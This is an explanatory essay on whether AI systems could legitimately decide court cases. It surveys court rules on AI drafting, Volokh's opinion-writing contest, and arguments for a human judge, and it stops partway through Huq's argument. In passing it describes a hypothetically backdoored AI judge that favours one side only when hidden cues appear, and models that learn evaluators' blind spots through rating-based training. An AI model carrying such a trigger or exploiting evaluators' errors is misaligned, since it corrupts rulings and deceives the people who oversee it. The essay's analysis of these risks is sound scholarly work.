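# Could an AI arbiter be trusted to judge people? Legitimacy, juries, verification and opaque rule

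## What an AI arbiter is and what courts allow today

An AI arbiter is an artificial-intelligence system whose output itself decides a dispute or a criminal charge. If it finds for the claimant, the defendant owes the money, and if it convicts, the accused is legally guilty. A tool that helps a human judge decide is not an AI arbiter, though the public often confuses the two.

The idea of an AI arbiter is old in fiction but recent in law. American courts consulted computed risk scores long before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but only the language models behind such chatbots can take in a case file and produce something that reads like a judgment. Judges now discuss the prospect openly. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports a prediction made in August 2026 by Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the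 head of civil justice in England and Wales). He said that litigants may come to prefer a ruling "in minutes by a machine at little or no cost" to a wait of months or years for a human one. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether people would have good reason to accept such a ruling, rather than whether they would accept it.

### Advising, drafting and deciding

The phrase "AI judge" covers three arrangements. In the mildest, software gives a judge a score, but the judge decides and can ignore it. For example, a Wisconsin judge passing sentence may see a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld this practice in State v. Loomis (2016).

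In another arrangement, called human review, the AI system drafts a decision and a person checks it, changes it if necessary, and signs it. The AI Arbitrator of the AAA-ICDR, an American arbitration body, works this way.

An AI is an arbiter in the full sense only when no human makes or reviews the decision. Vos gave the example of eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes between buyers and sellers each year, 90% of them without human intervention. That figure may overstate how many disputes the software rules on, because software of this kind settles many of them by steering the two sides towards a deal. Still, the automated cases end with or without a refund, and nobody at eBay has looked at them.

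These arrangements can gradually turn into one another, so a court could end up with an AI arbiter that nobody chose. Vos himself pointed out that if a judge faces 1,000 machine-made decisions, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval" of what the machine recommends. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a little over two working weeks, and five minutes is hardly enough to read the evidence. People tend to accept a machine's answer because it is usually right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice* reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, expects a gradual drift rather than a "dramatic coup by machine", with courts standardising first their summaries, then their risk scores, and finally their outcomes.

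### Acceptance, legitimacy and fair procedure

Acceptance means that people regard a decision as binding or fair. Researchers can measure it by asking people or by watching whether they comply. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, and a decision-maker can lack that right even if everyone accepts and obeys its decisions.

Whether people accept a judge's decisions is a separate question from whether the judge has the right to make them. Suppose a man with no appointment sets himself up as magistrate in a remote town, and for ten years everyone brings him their disputes and does as he says. He has no right to decide their cases, even though they all accept his rulings. In Brown v. Board of Education (1954), the Supreme Court had the authority to hold racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, but many white Southerners refused to treat the ruling as binding. In 1957 President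 Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black pupils could enter a school.

Vos's lecture covers both acceptance and legitimacy. He predicts that people will "come to have confidence" in machine-made decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones, which is a point about acceptance. He also warns that there are "important reasons of legal principle" against forcing such decisions on an unwilling party. This objection concerns legitimacy, and no amount of confidence among other litigants would answer it.

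Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is reached, regardless of who wins. Two tenants might lose eviction cases on the same facts, one after telling her story to a neutral judge who answered her main argument, and the other after receiving only a letter. Both results are equally right or wrong, but the second tenant has grounds to complain about how hers was reached. An AI arbiter could be procedurally fair or unfair, however accurate it is. It could listen to a tenant for six hours at no cost, or it could just have her fill in a form and send her a letter with the decision.

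### Three ways of being opaque

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it decided as it did. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three causes, each of which needs a different remedy. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state knows how the system works and won't tell. Disclosure solves that. The second is technical difficulty. Publishing the code doesn't help a defendant who can't read it, so he needs an expert just as he needs a lawyer. The third is complexity that defeats even the designers. The engineers who built a large language model can publish every number inside it and still be unable to explain why it rated one witness more believable than another.

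The distinction matters because a reform aimed at one cause may leave the others in place. A court that forces a vendor to disclose its source code has dealt with secrecy, but the defendant gains very little if the code turns out to hold a hundred billion numbers that no one can read as reasons.

### How a language model produces a judgment

A statistical risk score is simple by comparison. Its designers pick a short list of facts about a person, such as age and number of previous convictions, and use records of past offenders to work out how much weight to give each one. A common form adds the weighted facts into a sum *z* and turns it into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). In an invented example, *z* starts at −1, rises by 0.25 for each previous conviction and falls by 0.05 for each year of age over 18. A man of 20 with four convictions then gets *z* = −0.1 and a probability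 of reoffending of about 48%. A man of 40 with the same record gets *z* = −1.1 and about 25%. Anyone who has the weights can redo the sum and see that the results differ only because of age. Facts that are not on the list, such as the younger man having just found steady work, cannot affect the score. The score only estimates how often people with similar entries reoffended, so someone else has to decide the legal questions of guilt and punishment.

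A language model has no such list. Engineers adjust the numbers in a very large network until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next in an enormous quantity of text. They then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers and partly on problems whose solutions they can check. To get a judgment, a user gives the model the pleadings, the evidence and an instruction. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks a fragment and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats several thousand times. Recent models use the same process to write out long working before they answer.

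So the verdict and the reasons come out of one process, as text. It helps that any fact a person can put into words, including the new job, can affect the outcome. But irrelevant details such as a surname or clumsy phrasing can affect it too, and there is no table of weights to check for them. The same file may even produce different rulings on different runs, because the software usually picks among likely text fragments partly at random. Writing for Italian judges, Quattrociocchi (2026) warned that legal language is especially prone to creating an "illusion of understanding", because lawyers are trained to take well-ordered prose as a sign that somebody has thought the matter through.

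### What the law allows in late 2026

The court authorities of England, Italy, India, China and Quebec all say that a human judge must decide. They differ on how closely a machine may be involved in the decision, and especially on whether it may write the reasons.

England relies on the judges' own policy on AI. In October 2026 the judiciary published a position statement by Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI and the incoming Master of the Rolls. According to Legal Cheek, Birss wrote that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace judicial reasoning, and that the responsible judge must verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A single steering group is to oversee every tool and pilot. *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes pilots ranging from transcription to document summarisation.

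English judges may still choose to use AI, but each is personally and fully responsible for whatever is issued in their name. Birss gave this summary of the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) in a speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI*. In 2023 he became the first judge in Britain known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT, which he defended on the ground that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This is a good defence for a paragraph of settled law, but it is weaker for a draft that weighs two witnesses against each other, because a judge who reads the draft first may not have formed a view of their own to compare it with.

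The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the magistrate every decision on the meaning and application of the law, on the facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. Domani quoted this rule, from article 15, in *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive*, a commentary on an early test of it. In February 2026 a tax court in Palermo filed a ruling that still contained a chatbot's covering note saying that the text was now free of duplications and ready for insertion in the judgment. Domani's commentator saw no offence in the use of AI. The problem was that evidently nobody had reread the ruling, which makes it hard to describe the decision as reserved to the judge.

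The harder case came from Oristano, in Sardinia, where a civil ruling included the line "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment" (in translation), followed by an assurance that the paragraph would fit the approach the judge wanted. The losing company appealed. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal of Cagliari rejected the challenge. It found that someone had plainly used generative AI in the drafting, but that this did not prove the judge had delegated the interpreting, weighing or deciding, as Dire reported in *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza, Anf*. The company's lawyers have taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji*.

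The Cagliari court had a point, because the stray line refers to an approach that the judge wanted, which suggests he had already made up his mind and wanted help with the wording. Legal commentators quoted by La Verità in *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* drew the same distinction, between asking a system to set out a conclusion more clearly and asking it who is right. But to win, the company would have needed proof of delegation, which lies in the judge's chat history or in his head, and a losing party normally sees neither. If a leftover chatbot line is not enough to raise the question, a judge who lets the machine decide and then tidies the text is in practice beyond challenge. Matteo Pinna, who chairs the Cagliari bar, made a more basic objection, which implies that the paragraph was itself part of the decision. He told L'Unione Sarda, in *L'AI indossa la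 toga*, that a judge shows he has understood the case through the reasons he gives, and that a judge who delegates them will not notice when the reasoning fails.

Quebec's courts side with Pinna. They adopted joint guidelines in 2026, some months after the newspaper La Presse found references to non-existent cases in a judge's decision. Judges may have AI correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but may not use it to formulate the reasons for a decision, as Global News reported in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*. The Oristano paragraph would have breached these guidelines whatever the judge had concluded beforehand. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, ranked the uses similarly in a speech on 9 October 2026. He found the case for AI strongest in gathering information, more doubtful in analysing it or proposing outcomes, and weakest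 in formulating reasons, according to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act (2024), by contrast, does not expressly ban AI arbiters. It classes as "high-risk" any AI meant to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to a concrete case, along with similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The wording covers assistance, and a recital (an explanatory preface, without the force of an article) adds that final decision-making must remain a human activity. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. That law entered into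 force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the duties apply, the limits on a drafting tool bought by a court in the EU come mainly from national law, such as Italy's, and from the General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has given people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal effects.

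India may end up with some of the strictest rules. A committee of its Supreme Court, under Justice P. S. Narasimha, published draft regulations in 2026 and took comments until 20 June. The committee wrote that AI must "remain strictly subservient to human judgment", according to The Indian Express' *Supreme Court panel proposes complete ban on using AI to decide verdicts*. That headline is slightly too strong. The regulations would bar AI from adjudication and sentencing "without mandatory human-in-the-loop" and treat its output as advisory, which leaves room for an AI-written draft that a judge evaluates independently. They do forbid risk scoring outright, whether for bail, flight risk, reoffending or the credibility of a witness. Risk scoring is the mildest of the three arrangements, and American courts have used it for years.

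It would also prohibit any "opaque, or unexplainable" system in a process that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. Read literally, that would exclude every large language model, since nobody can fully explain one, though the same draft permits AI for legal research and for translating judgments. At least one Indian court, the Gujarat High Court, has gone further on drafting. It bars AI from drafting orders and from sentencing but allows it for research and drafting support. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* argues that this boundary will need more detail before judges can apply it. In China, where courts have automated more than most, the Supreme People's Court stated in December 2022 that AI may not decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances.

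Estonia never ran a "robot judge", although it has a reputation for having done so. In March 2019 the *Wired* article *Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So* reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design one for claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human. The story spread through newspapers and law journals, often as if the judge already existed. In 2022 the ministry called the report misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* and wrote that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps and relieve its courts of routine work.

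## The view that a decision should be judged by its quality, not its maker

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should evaluate what a judge produces and ignore how the judge produces it. If a program reliably writes sound opinions (the texts in which judges give reasons for their rulings), he saw no good reason to refuse it the job, even if nothing inside it resembles human thought. Courts that reserve the decision to a human, by contrast, treat who or what decides as important. Volokh offered his argument as a thought experiment, more than three years before ChatGPT, and acknowledged that nobody might ever build such a program.

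### The opinion-writing contest

Volokh named his test after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten human judges of average ability write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts, perhaps retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. The standard is the average judge because most litigants will never get the best judge in the country. For a seat on a supreme court, the human contestants would be experienced appellate judges, so the program would have to meet a higher standard.

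To do well, an opinion must persuade the panellists to agree with its result, not just to admire it as clever advocacy. Volokh chose this criterion because lawyers disagree about which rulings are correct, fair or wise, and the same lawyer will often call several answers defensible. A panellist can say whether an opinion convinced her without deciding what makes a ruling correct.

Volokh also used persuasion to explain how software that argues cases could become software that decides them. A business would gladly buy software that writes briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file, if those briefs persuaded judges as often as its lawyers' briefs do. To turn that software into a judge, its developers would have it write the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each opinion is, and rule for the result with the highest estimate. In an invented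 contract case, if its best opinion for the buyer scores 0.7 and its best for the seller scores 0.6, the buyer wins.

Under Volokh's proposal, the program that wins the contest would first draft opinions for a human judge to edit and sign. If judges almost never needed to change the drafts, he would let the program decide alone, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's drafts once it makes her a partner. He saw a drawback in keeping the human judge, who might overrule a good draft out of prejudice or friendship. He would try the program first on businesses that agree to AI arbitration, and he accepted that the US Constitution would need amending before an AI could serve as a federal judge. In a lecture at Stanford, reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said he could see little reason to favour human judges once a test had shown their work to be worse.

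Volokh's test of fact-finding would score contestants on accuracy rather than persuasiveness, using recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know who lied. His whole scheme is conditional on engineers being able to protect the program adequately against hacking, because someone who alters a popular program could control the outcome of every case in a state, whereas a bribe corrupts one judge.

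### D'Amato's impartial computer

The idea that a machine might look fairer than a judge is much older than language models. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), Anthony D'Amato imagined a computer loaded with the facts and the winner of every reported case in a jurisdiction. It would use multiple regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with a win for the claimant (+1) or the defendant (−1). A lawyer would type in the facts of a new case and get a score. The claimant would win with a score of 0.476 and lose with a score of −0.77, while a score near zero would mean that the precedents conflict. Juries would still find the facts, and a higher court could review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

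D'Amato, who taught law at Northwestern University, observed that the public suspects judges of being unable to escape their prejudices or their privileged class position. A computer would give the same answer on the same facts whatever the litigant's race, wealth or manners, so he thought the law might seem more impartial to "the man on the street". He also assumed that the computer would actually be impartial unless somebody programmed in a bias, but his own design shows why this is too optimistic. He noticed that the computer might find that parties with a certain number of letters in their names tend to win, so he wanted researchers to remove irrelevant facts by hand. But if past judges favoured landlords, their records contain too many wins for landlords, and the regression will favour landlords too, even after someone deletes every name.

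By 2019 Volokh assumed that biased records could produce a biased program, and he proposed testing for the bias by experiment. Testers would submit a case twice, changing only a witness's race, and erase the program's memory of the first version before submitting the second. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who would remember the case. The program has this advantage even if nobody understands how it works. But the test finds only the biases that testers think to look for, as Volokh admitted.

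### How far human judges differ

Volokh's usual reply to complaints about AI judges is that human judges are not a high standard to meet. Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge measured one of their failings, inconsistent sentencing, in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), for the research arm of the US federal courts. They sent identical reports on convicted offenders to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and asked each what sentence he would impose. In an extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. For a bank robbery, they ranged from five to 18 years. Because the judges all read the same reports, differences between the offenders cannot explain the spread.

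These are the extremes of 50 answers, so two judges picked at random would usually have been closer. The judges also answered on paper, without seeing a defendant or hearing lawyers argue. In 1984 Congress responded to such disparities by ordering sentencing guidelines, which narrow a judge's choice without replacing the judge. Still, the study is strong evidence that a defendant's sentence in 1974 depended on the judge as well as the case.

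It doesn't follow that a machine would sentence better, since a program that gave every extortionist 20 years would be perfectly consistent. D'Amato stipulated a computer that always returns the same decision on the same facts, but a language model may not, for the reasons given earlier.

Stronger evidence would show that a machine makes fewer mistakes, and there is some for bail. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Michael Hasday, 2025) quotes a 2018 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York City. In their simulation, an algorithm that jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, but chose different ones, could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. But bail differs from most judging because a judge is mainly predicting what a defendant will do. Later events can show whether that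 prediction was right, which isn't true of a ruling on what an ambiguous contract meant.

Hasday, a law professor at St. Thomas University in Florida, worked out when even a sceptic would have to agree that a machine is more accurate. His model was baseball, where umpires miscall about 8% of pitches and a radar tracking system miscalls hardly any. Of every hundred cases, let *A* be the number with a clear right answer and *B* the number on which competent judges would disagree. Let *C* be the share of clear cases that humans get wrong and *D* the share that the machine gets wrong. If

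*A* × (*C* − *D*) > *B*,

the machine comes out ahead even on the harshest assumption, that it gets every disputed case wrong and the humans get every one right. With 95 clear pitches, 5 disputed ones, and error rates of 8% and zero, the left side is 7.6, which is more than 5.

Courts rarely see such a favourable mix, because people tend to settle or drop disputes with an obvious outcome. If only 60 cases in a hundred were clear and the error rates stayed the same, the machine would gain 4.8 cases, while 40 would be disputed. Hasday thought asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications might come closer to baseball, since lawyers don't select those cases in the same way. To compare the machine with its judges in most other litigation, a court needs some way to grade answers on which experts disagree, which Volokh's contest is meant to provide.

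### When a worse decision is worth having

A machine might also be the better choice despite making more mistakes than a judge, if it is fast and cheap enough. Richard Posner, a federal judge who applied economics to law, described the aim of legal procedure as minimising the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the system. In an invented example, a claimant is owed £5,000. A human court wrongly rejects 5% of good claims and costs her £2,500 in fees, so her expected loss is £250 plus £2,500, or £2,750. An AI arbiter wrongly rejects 15% and costs £50, for an expected loss of £800. She should choose the machine, and more so if the human court takes two years. The expected losses are equal for a claim of £24,500. For a claim of £100,000, they are £7,500 with the court and £15,050 with the AI, so she should choose the judge.

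Someone who can't afford the £2,500 will never get a decision from the human court, so its accuracy is irrelevant to her. Volokh relied on this point. He expected much of the public to overlook the fact that a judge was a machine if it ended a system they see as slow and rigged in favour of people who can afford lawyers. Such calculations should also use the error rate of real, busy judges for the human court. Hasday cites a survey in which many federal judges admitted that their caseloads left them no time to read some of the precedents from their own circuit.

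D'Amato argued for speed mainly on preliminary questions, such as which court should hear a case or which state's law applies. He thought the side with the weaker case has an incentive to argue these endlessly to wear the other side down. His example was the lawsuit in Dickens's *Bleak House*, which goes on until it has consumed the estate in dispute. On such questions, he believed, most people would prefer a cheap and prompt decision to a right one. He made an exception for a person on trial for his life, for whom the right decision "seems always preferable". The sums above show why, since they require putting a value on a mistake and nobody has a convincing value for ten years in prison.

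Even in small civil claims, where a claimant might choose a less accurate arbiter to save money, the extra mistakes also affect defendants, who may have had no choice. If an AI arbiter costs £50 a case, a debt collector can file 10,000 claims, and people who owe nothing will lose some of them. So low cost is a much better reason to offer both sides an AI arbiter than to impose one on them.

### Persuasive opinions that are wrong

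An obvious objection to Volokh's contest is that a good writer can defend a bad decision. Volokh replied that a panellist who is really persuaded has concluded that the decision is correct, and that it makes little sense to tell a judge that she keeps convincing you but is still bad at judging. He added that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation by skilled advocates.

The reply works for pure questions of law. If the panel knows the statute and the precedents, an opinion that convinces them has passed about as hard a test as anyone can set, and a harder one than most human judges face before appointment. The reply works less well when the panel also relies on the opinion for information. Suppose a builder sues for extra work, and the opinion against him leaves out an email in which the owner approved it. The opinion may still read very well, and a program that ranks its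 drafts by persuasiveness may rank the draft without the email higher. Retired judges learned to resist advocates in courtrooms where an opponent answered, but nobody answers the opinions in Volokh's contest. The organisers could solve much of this problem by giving the panel the whole case file and letting the losing side's lawyer comment before the vote.

The result also depends on what the panel values. Volokh accepted this, saying that a panel that values compassion can score for it. But in experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, a language model followed precedent where human judges were swayed by sympathy. This suggests that a panel of strict lawyers might appoint a different program from a panel of merciful ones.

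Volokh acknowledged that the winning opinion need not truly describe how the program reached its result. He wanted the program to find the result with the best available justification and then supply that justification. He said that human judges often do the same without knowing it.

### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

A program may pass because it shares the panellists' blind spots. If both overrate confident witnesses, the program's opinions will look sound to the panel. With language models, this overlap need not be a coincidence, because developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers. A model can learn what human readers like, including what they wrongly like, before the panel reviews its opinions.

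Volokh conceded that evaluators have hidden biases and fall for fallacies. He answered that the same flawed people choose human judges, and that without an objective measure the best anyone can do is pick evaluators they trust. This is a convincing reason not to hold AI candidates to a special standard, but it leaves out scale. When a president appoints a judge with a blind spot, other judges without it hear other cases and sit on the appeals. A single program that wins the contest may decide every case, so its blind spot would affect all of them. Volokh raised the danger of one program deciding everything when he discussed hacking, but it applies just as much to unintentional errors.

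In his discussion of juries, he did suggest a remedy, which is to have several programs from rival companies vote. How much this helps depends on whether the programs make different mistakes. If three programs are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time, but if all three err on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single program. Companies that train on much the same text with similar methods would have to measure whether their programs err independently rather than assume it.

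### Cases unlike the test

A program that does well on test cases may fail on later ones. Test cases for fact-finding are also unusual, because the organisers must know the truth, which courts seldom learn even after a verdict. Researchers can only estimate how often innocent people are convicted, for example. Volokh acknowledged this problem, but asked why we should trust a machine less than humans on unsolved cases if it matches humans on the solved ones.

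Volokh acknowledged in his essay that human judges' mistakes are at least familiar, and that no set of magic words is likely to make a human judge rule for a litigant, whereas nobody knows whether that holds for an AI. A law firm partner can trust an associate with new kinds of work because he has known many associates, and people who handle one kind of case sensibly tend to handle others sensibly too. Nobody has such experience with a new program. Litigants will also look for its weaknesses. If they can run it themselves, they can submit thousands of versions of a claim and file the one that wins. Volokh recognized this problem, and he also recognized that keeping the program secret would stop outsiders from checking it for bias. He proposed rerunning the contest every three years, which would catch a program that had become outdated, although by then it might have decided three years' worth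 of cases badly.

Hacking is the hardest version of the problem. Volokh imagined somebody secretly reprogramming the judges to favour one side only when a case contains certain cues. Such a program would write excellent opinions in the contest, as long as none of the ten cases contained the cue. The contest therefore can't show that an AI judge is secure, which Volokh's conclusion requires. Reading the code may not help either, since he expected successful designs to rely on machine learning that people can't easily read. He was optimistic mainly because armed forces will need secure AI for their own purposes and will probably find general solutions. That is a hope, and his argument supports appointing an AI judge only if it can be secured.

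### Judges who make law

A judge who decides a question that no statute or precedent settles makes a rule for everyone. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that "an algorithm could've given us Dred Scott or Korematsu". In Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court held that black Americans could not be citizens, and in Korematsu (1944), it upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Calo meant that a machine would not know, decades later, that it had been wrong. D'Amato had already listed frozen precedent among the drawbacks of his computer. He thought legislatures could update the law instead, and more fairly, because a new statute applies to the future, while a judge who changes the rule mid-case surprises the losing party.

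Volokh has a good answer to the objection that AI judges would freeze the law. A new contest every three years, with evaluators who hold current values, could update the law faster than human judges who keep their seats for decades. To stop the law changing too fast, he would give the evaluators staggered terms of, say, 18 years. He was less confident that a program could foresee the effects of a new rule, and conceded that the contest is a poor test of this because the evaluators' own foresight is poor.

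Curtis Karnow, a retired California judge, objected in *Algorithms and the persuadable judge* (2020) that "algorithms might persuade, but only humans can be persuaded". The objection matters most when an advocate is asking the court to change its mind about the law. Volokh's approach suggests testing it by giving the program a better brief and seeing whether the ruling changes. If it does, argument can affect the program's rulings, whether or not we call that persuasion.

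A bigger difficulty is that the evaluators could gain power over future cases. Volokh accepted that for a supreme court the evaluators might be elected politicians, who could try out each program on the controversies they care about. Human nominees usually refuse to say how they would decide a future case, but a program can be made to answer. The politicians who choose it would therefore know much of how it would rule, and to that extent would be deciding cases before anyone had brought them. Volokh regarded this as better-informed selection, and said the programs could be set to refuse such questions if people disliked it. But a panel that can't see how a program would rule on the disputed questions can't apply his test to them.

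For the most divisive questions, such as abortion, Volokh suggested an all-human council with power to review the AI court's decisions. Its members would be chosen for wisdom or moral standing, and the AI chief justice would keep about 90% of the job. The council would address most of the worry about machines making law, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that only the output matters, because Volokh accepted that people may want to keep these decisions for themselves "no matter how high quality" the AI's would be. If the public may insist on a human for that reason, a defendant facing 20 years in prison could argue that he should be allowed to as well.

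## The view that people are owed a human judge

A defendant who insists on a human judge has to show that a human decision has value even when a machine would have reached the same one. Accuracy can't be the basis of his claim, because machines could one day be more accurate than judges. Lawmakers accepted a similar claim before anyone had explained it well. In 1978 France barred courts from judging a person's conduct on the basis of an automated personality profile, and the European Union followed in 1995 with a wider rule on automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020) looked for the reasoning behind the 1995 rule and found little record of it.

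### Being heard

Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, thought that a court's judgment is distinguished by how the parties take part in it. People take part in an election by voting, in a contract by bargaining, and in a court case by presenting evidence and arguing. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote his 1978 essay, which warned that whatever "destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication itself". A judge who sleeps through the defence destroys the meaning of the defendant's participation, even if the verdict is right.

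D'Amato's computer would fail Fuller's test, since a lawyer could type in the facts but had no way to argue about them. Chen and colleagues infer from Fuller that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines can't respond to reason. A language model does read the arguments, and a good argument can change its answer, but the change has to come from the argument's merits. If a lawyer could win by adding ten pages of confident padding, the program wouldn't be responding to her reasons. Human judges are sometimes swayed by padding too, and nothing in Fuller's account implies that only a human could pass. As Huq points out, Fuller didn't think that a judge must always give reasons. On his account, a human who listens to the arguments can judge a case without explaining the verdict, but a program that prints ten pages of reasons hasn't judged it if the arguments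 made no difference to the result.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, emphasizes respect. In a passage that Chen and colleagues also quote, he describes law as treating people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present" on how a rule applies to them. For example, before a council evicts a tenant, it has to let her say that she did pay, or that the rule on late rent wasn't meant to cover a week when her bank was shut. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato that makes a similar point about doctors. One doctor gives orders, while the other wins the patient's cooperation before treating him. Plato's speakers agree that the second is the better doctor, though both are trying to cure the same illness.

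A state can show respect through the procedures it sets up, even though respect is an attitude and so may seem like something only a person can show. A voter has no complaint if a machine counts her ballot, as long as it counts everyone's equally. An AI arbiter that gave each tenant a full hearing and answered her points would arguably treat her with more respect than a judge who had to get through forty evictions in a morning. Huq adds that a human hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines your failings in public and may dislike you. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people rated an AI judge's proceedings as fairer when the proceedings included a hearing.

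The comparison with ballots is weaker in criminal cases. Convicting a man of fraud means blaming him as well as deciding what happens to him, and blame seems to need somebody who thinks he did wrong. An apology loses most of its value when you learn that a program wrote it and nobody meant it, and the same may be true of condemnation. If so, a man on trial for fraud has a better claim to a human judge than a driver disputing a parking fine, whose main interest is getting an answer to her argument.

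### Someone to answer for the punishment

Locking a man in a room for ten years is a serious crime unless there is a very good reason for it. According to the argument from responsibility, whoever decides to do it must be able to give him that reason and take the blame if it was a bad one. On this view, a person has to decide, because a program has nothing to lose and deleting it wouldn't punish it, so it can't take the blame.

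One reply is that someone else could answer for the program, such as the minister who introduced it. Human judges also answer for less than the argument suggests. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a woman could not sue the Indiana judge who had approved her sterilisation when she was 15, without a hearing and without her knowledge. Jurors usually don't have to explain their verdicts.

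But a judge can answer for a decision without being liable for damages. Judge Stump paid none, yet his name is on the case and law students still read about what he did. A minister can't answer for an AI arbiter's rulings in this way. She can explain why she bought a system with a 3% error rate, but not why it sentenced a particular man to ten years, because she doesn't know his case. That is a good reason to want a human judge for serious crimes. Some philosophers also want the judge to be someone who could stand trial themselves, a condition called role-reversibility that matters most in the argument for juries.

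The argument from responsibility supports having a human work through the case, but gives little support to having one only approve the result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and draft rulings, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. After five minutes, the referee can take the blame for a ruling but can hardly explain it beyond repeating the draft.

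### Equity, mercy and a forty-month sentence

Aristotle observed that because laws are general, they will sometimes give results their makers would have rejected. Equity corrects those results. A judge shows mercy, by contrast, when the rule works as intended and the offender deserves the punishment, but the judge gives him less.

Suppose the sentence for burglary is 36 months, plus 12 for each earlier conviction, with a third off for pleading guilty. A man of 50 with two earlier convictions pleads guilty and gets (36 + 24) × 2/3 = 40 months. If both convictions were for taking apples from a neighbour's shed when he was 15, he gets extra time that the legislature meant for professional burglars. An equitable judge would ignore those convictions and give him 24 months.

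Suppose the earlier burglaries were serious, but his doctors give him a year to live. The rule fits him perfectly. His illness doesn't make him less guilty, and his victims lost just as much. But with a 40-month sentence he will die in prison, and a merciful judge might suspend it so that he can die at home.

A program that applied the rule alone would return 40 months both times. A language model could do better, since it can read the doctors' letter and the story about the apples. Equity mainly requires understanding what a rule is for, and nothing in principle prevents a program from working that out. Mercy is harder to delegate to a program. If lawmakers tell it to suspend the sentence of anyone with less than 18 months to live, a man with 19 months gets nothing, and they have only written a more generous rule. If they leave the decision to the program's discretion, it may send one dying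 man home and keep another in prison, and nobody may be able to say why. Human judges are inconsistent too, but a judge who spares a man chooses to give up a punishment she could have imposed. Perhaps that choice makes it mercy, though the dying man may care only about getting home.

Tasioulas defends a strong role for both equity and mercy in judging, while noting that Kantians and utilitarians are sceptical of mercy. A strict Kantian thinks justice requires the punishment the offender deserves, and a utilitarian wants leniency only when it does more good than harm. Huq objects instead that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy can't give anyone a right to a human judge. But people can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), for example, gives everyone under sentence of death the right to seek a pardon.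 Huq also notes, however, that officials can sometimes show mercy after a machine has decided, and a governor who can pardon the dying burglar would give him what he needs. So the argument from mercy supports having a human somewhere in the system, but not necessarily as the judge.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq wrote mostly about decisions that governments make in bulk, with enough past data to predict from, such as bail and welfare claims. Because people design all the tools, he took a right to a human decision to mean a right to human review after the machine has decided. He concluded that neither accuracy, participation, individual treatment nor a fairer balance of power could justify such a right.

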